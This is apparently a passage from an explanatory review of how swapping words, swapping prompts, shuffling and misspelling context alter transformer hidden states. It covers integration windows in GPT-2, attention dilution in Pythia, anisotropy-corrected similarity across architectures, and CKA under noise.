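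## What do the two controls show about the internal states of transformers?

No published study seems to have compared a transformer's hidden states on the same passage after a shuffled context and after a swapped one. Studies that used one control at a time show that the effect of a swapped word or prompt shrinks with distance, more slowly in deeper layers than in the first layer. In Llama 3.1, shuffling the distant part of a book changed later states only slightly, while shuffling nearby text changed them a lot. Because these studies differ in models, texts and measures, they can't show how much of a transformer's state depends on the words in its context and how much on their order.

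### Why an LSTM's half-life does not carry over

In an LSTM, an altered context can affect how the network processes later words only through its current state. If two runs reach the same state at some word of the shared segment, they stay the same from then on, because the remaining words are identical. A transformer can still attend to the altered words at any later point, so its two runs can have almost the same state at one word and clearly different states twenty words later.

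Activation differences may grow, persist throughout the segment, or vanish and return, and a half-life describes none of these patterns well. For example, after the sentences about the queen and the lawyer, a unit that links pronouns to people might have similar values in both runs until "her", so its activation difference would be small at first and then grow.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports a similar delay in text that a model generates freely. A tiny disturbance of the prompt could leave the first generated tokens unchanged but alter a later one. When the researchers limited attention to a window of intermediate size, the prompt passed out of the window before any token changed, and the outputs from the original and disturbed prompts never diverged.

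Even a steady decline needs a different interpretation. The attention weights at each word add up to 1, so a context of fixed length tends to get a smaller share as the text after it grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, calls this dilution. If a layer attended equally to every token, a context of P tokens would have this share of the attention after t more tokens:

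P / (P + t)

For a context of nine tokens, the share falls to a half after nine more tokens, but takes another 18 to fall to a quarter. For a context of 90 tokens, it would take 90 more to fall to a half. The half-life therefore depends on the length of the context and on where the researcher starts counting, even within the same layer.

A word's position also matters differently in transformers and recurrent models. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compares Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a modern recurrent model. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of a text influenced the last token more than those in the middle did, whereas in Mamba the nearest tokens had most of the influence. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found similar peaks in influence at both ends even in a scrambled story. A shuffle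 that changes the first word may therefore strongly affect a transformer, although that word usually has the least influence in an LSTM.

### Swapping one word at a time

In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) avoided some of these problems by changing a single word. They took 600-word sequences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, and removed punctuation and capitalization. They used a second language model to find the five most probable alternatives for a word and swapped in one of them. They then measured how much each unit of GPT-2 Small changed at that word and at later ones.

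Let vᵢ(j) be a unit's value at position j of sequence i, and vᵢᵏ(j) its value at the same position after a swap at position k. The unit's integration window is the average change at each distance Δ from the swapped word:

θ(Δ) = (1 / IK) Σᵢ Σₖ |vᵢ(k + Δ) − vᵢᵏ(k + Δ)|

I is the number of sequences and K is the number of swaps. The researchers divided each window by its value at distance 0, which was always the largest. This puts all units on the same scale but removes information about how strongly each unit responded to the swap.

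They compared many types of curve, and a mixture of a power law and an exponential gave the best fit in every layer:

θ(Δ) / θ(0) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The weight c is the power law's share, and a and b set how fast the two parts fall. An exponential loses the same fraction at every word, as the leaky unit does, while a power law loses a smaller fraction with each word and so has a much longer tail.

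| Median across units | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the power law, c | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| Power-law exponent, a | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| Exponential rate, b | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

All three changes lengthen the window. At a rate of 4.386, the exponential part falls to about 1% after one word, while at 0.697 it falls to about half. Most of the influence of distant words comes from the power law, even though its weight is only 0.274. In the last layer, the total area under the power-law part was 20 times that under the exponential part.

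Suppose a unit has c = 0.25, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, values close to those for later layers. Its response to the swap halves in a little over one word. By word 10 the response has fallen to 7.6% of its starting size, but it then takes another 32 words to halve again. A researcher who reported only the first half-life would rank this unit among the fastest, although 2.5% of the original response remains after 100 words.

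Skrill and Norman-Haignere also tested whether the window depends on sentence boundaries. They joined five 12-word sentences without any punctuation and compared swaps on either side of each boundary. The first word of a sentence can affect the other eleven words of the same sentence. The last word of the previous sentence can affect words at the same distances, but only across the boundary. If only distance mattered, the two sets of effects would be equal. (The printed formula sums over positions before the swapped word, where a swap has no effect in GPT-2, so it presumably should refer to the positions after it.)

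The median difference between the two rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12, so in deeper layers a word affected its own sentence more than the next one. The result was similar with sentences of 8 and 36 words and with phrases of 6 words, but somewhat weaker in natural paragraphs, where neighbouring sentences are related. Paragraph boundaries had no greater effect than sentence boundaries, although the test paragraphs, written by ChatGPT, did not always change topic.

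LLaMA, a larger model than GPT-2, showed the same two trends. Its windows lengthened mainly because the weight of the power law increased, while the two rates of decline changed little. RoBERTa, which processes text in both directions, had symmetric windows that also lengthened with depth. An untrained GPT-2 had nearly flat windows beyond distance 0 and no boundary effect, so the shape of the trained model's windows and the boundary effect both come from training.

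A one-word swap has clear advantages over swapping a whole context. The changed word is at an exact distance from each measurement, whereas a whole-context swap changes words at many distances at once, so their effects can't be separated. A one-word swap also keeps the context's length and nearly all its words the same. It usually preserves the topic, and a replacement that is probable in context is less likely to produce an obvious break.

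A model's internal states can change little after a one-word swap even when the word's information is important, because other words may carry the same information. If a text mentions both a queen and her crown, replacing "queen" leaves "crown" as a clue, so the model's later states may hardly change. Swapping the whole context would remove both clues.

The method also doesn't test the use of word order, because every other word stays where it was. The boundary effect doesn't show that GPT-2 used word order either. The model had to detect the boundaries without punctuation, but the joined sentences also differed in topic, and a model could detect a change of topic from the words alone. Repeating the swaps after shuffling the words within each sentence would help, because this would disrupt word order but keep the changes of topic. A more direct test of order would exchange two words of the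 context, such as "queen" and "fisherman", and measure the same curve.

### Swapping a whole prompt

Xiang's experiment is much closer to the LSTM experiment. Xiang put two different prompts before the same human-written continuation and measured the difference between the hidden states at each token of the continuation. The second prompt was either a copy of the first with one word replaced, a paraphrase of it, a French translation of it, or an unrelated sentence. Xiang used 100 pairs of prompts for each of these four kinds of change, with eight continuations per pair, and tested Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion.

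The difference between two prompts shrank approximately as a power law:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

A larger α means a faster decline. These are the averages over the four kinds of change for the smallest Pythia model:

| Layer (of 12) | α before training | α after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

With an exponent of 0.66, the difference at token 10 halves by about token 29, and the difference at token 100 by about token 286. The difference also shrinks more slowly in the trained model's deeper layers than in its first layer, which agrees with the longer windows that Skrill and Norman-Haignere found.

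In untrained models, Skrill and Norman-Haignere found flat windows, while Xiang found a decline in every layer. Both results probably arise because an untrained model attends almost equally to all earlier tokens. At any one point, a distant word therefore has about as much influence as a near one. But as more text follows Xiang's prompt, the prompt's share of the attention falls.

Deeper layers retain the difference for longer because the prompt can affect them in two ways. A later token can attend to the prompt directly, or to continuation tokens that already carry information from the prompt. Xiang calls the second path relay. Relay can't occur in layer 1, because the continuation tokens enter that layer with identical vectors in both runs. In the untrained model, relay accounted for 73–97% of the remaining squared difference in the deeper layers by the end of the measured text. After training,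 the effects of the two paths partly cancel, so their separate shares are hard to interpret.

To test whether dilution causes the decline, Xiang increased the model's attention to the prompt as the text grew. In layer 11 of the trained model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Increasing attention by the same amount to a stretch at the start of the continuation lowered it only to 0.53. Boosting attention to the prompt also raised perplexity by 16%, so the model no longer worked quite normally. Still, the comparison is good evidence that dilution contributes to the decline.

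Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors, if the attention scores stay within fixed limits and the states do not become too small before the model rescales them. For trained models, this bound applies only to texts far longer than those in the experiment, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured exponents.

The most useful result for comparing shuffling and swapping is that, in layer 11 of the trained model, the effect of changing the whole context faded at nearly the same rate as the effect of changing one word. The exponent was 0.70 when the prompts were unrelated sentences and 0.69 when they differed in one word. This supports the objection to comparing only timescales in the LSTM.

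However, the rate at which differences fade depends somewhat on the content. Differences between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59. Before training, the four kinds of change had nearly the same exponent, so the model learns this dependence during training.

In one experiment, Xiang shuffled the sentences of the shared continuation, keeping the words within each sentence in order, but never shuffled the prompt. Shuffling the continuation lowered the exponents by 0.09–0.18 in the deeper layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, so the prompt's effect lasted longer. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives these layers more relevant recent material to attend to, but did not test this. A timescale thus depends on the coherence of the shared segment as well as on the context before it.

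Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found a similar trend across layers without altering any text. They measured how similar a model's states are at two positions in the same text. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. This may be because deeper layers retain more information, or because the text is still about the same subject 200 words later and each new sentence provides fresh evidence of it.

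### Shuffling a long context

Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, used only shuffling. They divided books into a long prefix and a short suffix, shuffled the tokens (not whole words) in part of the prefix, and compared the hidden states at the same suffix tokens. The shuffled part began at the start of the prefix, and they extended it progressively closer to the suffix.

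The measure starts from the cosine similarity between the two states of a suffix token, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. This average can be misleading, because all the states of some models point in roughly the same direction. A similarity of 0.95 means that little has changed if unrelated states have a similarity of 0.30, but not if they have one of 0.99. Sun and Hsieh therefore subtract the average similarity A between different tokens' states, known as the anisotropy:

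ACCS = average cos(h, h′) − A

Here h is the state after the original prefix, and h′ is the state after the shuffled one. ACCS stands for anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity. A low ACCS is supposed to mean that the order of the prefix strongly affects the state.

The researchers trained six models of about 0.5 billion parameters on the same web text and also tested four Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The results differed between architectures:

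| Type of model | Effect of extending the shuffle towards the suffix |
|---|---|
| Recurrent (Mamba-2 and mLSTM) | ACCS stays flat, then drops suddenly near the suffix |
| Transformer with ALiBi, a position signal that favours nearby tokens | The same |
| Llama 3.1 | Similar, with a strong effect of nearby text |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrence | ACCS declines gradually from the start |
| Transformer with RoPE, a rotary position signal, beyond its training length | ACCS is low, wherever the shuffle ends |

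The result for Llama 3.1 resembles the findings on prediction loss, where the order of distant words also had little effect. Sun and Hsieh suspect that the models were trained on these books or similar ones and didn't need the distant text, so they also tested random tokens with a repeating pattern. As the prefix grew, shuffling it changed the states of the attention-based and hybrid models more and more. In the fully recurrent models, ACCS stayed level up to about 4,000 tokens and then fell. A flat curve on books is therefore not evidence that a model's states can't reflect the order of distant text.

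The correction for anisotropy makes ACCS hard to compare across models. If shuffling changes nothing, the average cosine is 1 and ACCS is 1 − A, which is 0.70 for a model with an anisotropy of 0.30 but only 0.10 for one with an anisotropy of 0.90. The first model would also score 0.10 if shuffling reduced its average cosine to 0.40, so the same score can mean no change in one model and a large change in another. Dividing ACCS by 1 − A would separate these two cases, giving 0.14 for the first model and 1 for the second.

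Sun and Hsieh think that transformers with RoPE take up too much noise from distant text when the input exceeds their training length, but they also note that the low scores come mainly from high anisotropy. The states may have become similar to each other for a reason that has little to do with the order of the prefix. Comparisons between models with similar anisotropy are therefore safer.

Shuffling can also change the correction, A. In every model, suffix states became more similar to each other as the researchers shuffled the prefix in larger windows. They calculate A from states after both the original and the shuffled prefixes, so ACCS can fall partly because A has risen.

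The study shows that loss gives incomplete information about a model's internal state. Sun and Hsieh varied a setting of the RoPE signal to produce more than 40 versions of one model. Versions with the same perplexity could differ in ACCS and in how well they retrieved a piece of information from a long text.

However, the study can't compare the effects of words and order because it has no swapped condition. Sun and Hsieh suggest replacing tokens as a next step.

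### Shuffling and spelling errors in GPT-2

Chan and colleagues compared shuffling with random tokens and four other kinds of disturbance, including random characters and typing errors. GPT-2's hidden states stayed comparatively similar to the originals after shuffling and changed most after the two kinds of character error.

They measured this with *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. Put the states for a text into a matrix X, with a row for each token position and a column for each unit, and the states for the altered text into a matrix Y. Subtract each column's average, so that every column has a mean of zero. Then

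CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the positions have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both versions. Because of the centring, adding the same amount to a unit's value at every position makes no difference, whereas an activation difference would register it. The researchers also removed the five units whose values varied most, since a few extreme units can dominate the result.

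The paper shows the CKA values as a heat map without printing the numbers. It gives exact figures for the effects on GPT-2's output:

| Disturbance | Loss | Difference in generated text (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 0 |
| Random characters, 5% | 6.10 | 0.54 |
| Random characters, 30% | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| Typing errors, 30% | 7.19 | 0.80 |
| Shuffling, 30% | 6.02 | 0.39 |
| Synonyms, 30% | 5.43 | 0.42 |

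The percentages don't represent equal amounts of disturbance. A 30% shuffle rearranges one window containing about 30% of the tokens. Random-character noise at 30% gives each character a 30% chance of being replaced, so a five-letter word has an 83% chance of containing at least one error. Even at 5% noise, that chance is 23%. Measured by damaged words, 5% character noise is closer to the 30% shuffle, and their losses are also much closer (6.10 and 6.02).

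Shuffling and character errors also differ in which positions they affect. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so shuffling a window can't change the states before it. If the window is placed at random in a 128-token text, about 45 positions on average come before it and have identical states in the original and shuffled versions. Character errors occur throughout the text and leave few positions unaffected.

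Misspelling a word can also split it into more tokens, which shifts every later word to a new position. CKA then compares the states of different words, a problem Chan and colleagues point out themselves. Shuffling and random token replacement both keep the number of tokens the same, so they are easier to compare with each other than with character errors.

The researchers also examined GPT-2's 144 *attention heads*, the parts of its layers that each compute their own attention weights, under token replacement and shuffling. They replaced each head's output on the disturbed text with its output on the original and measured how much the loss recovered. Recovery tended to be greater for heads that more strongly make the model repeat tokens they attend to, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for token replacement and 0.60 for shuffling. The same kind of head may therefore matter in both cases, but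 the correlations don't establish that copying is the cause.

Every measurement in the experiment includes both the disturbed text and the words around it. To find out what a transformer retains from a disturbed context, the researchers would have to compute CKA only on an unchanged passage that follows that context.

### The nearest evidence from larger models

Some recent studies scramble text and measure how similar different models' internal states are. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses representational similarity analysis, which compares how each model groups a set of sentences. The similarity between models was 0.47 when both received intact sentences. It fell to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, to 0.22 when it received the same words in scrambled order, and to 0.21 when it received word lists.

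In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases. In deeper layers, paraphrases became closer to the originals, while scrambled sentences fell further behind through the middle of the network. This suggests that early states depend mostly on which words occur, and later states more on the sentence's meaning. Unfamiliarity could explain part of the drop for scrambled text, since two models may respond differently to strange input.

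*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) also found that models were less similar to each other with scrambled contexts than with real ones, especially in deeper layers. Neither study measures how long a context's effect lasts, because neither tracks models through an unchanged passage after the altered text.

The result also depends on which states are compared. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* averages the states of all the tokens in a text and compares this average with that of a shuffled version. For the transformer T5, the cosine similarity was 0.906 after shuffling blocks of eight words and 0.729 after shuffling single words. The averaged states of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less. The paper doesn't conclude that these two models ignore order, since averaging over tokens can hide changes at particular words.

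*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) identified units in Llama-3.2-1B that respond to particular languages, then repeated the search after shuffling the words within each sentence. For many languages, a substantial share of the same units appeared again. Units that respond to vocabulary would be expected to reappear, because French words identify a text as French in any order. The result provides little evidence about units that track who warned whom.
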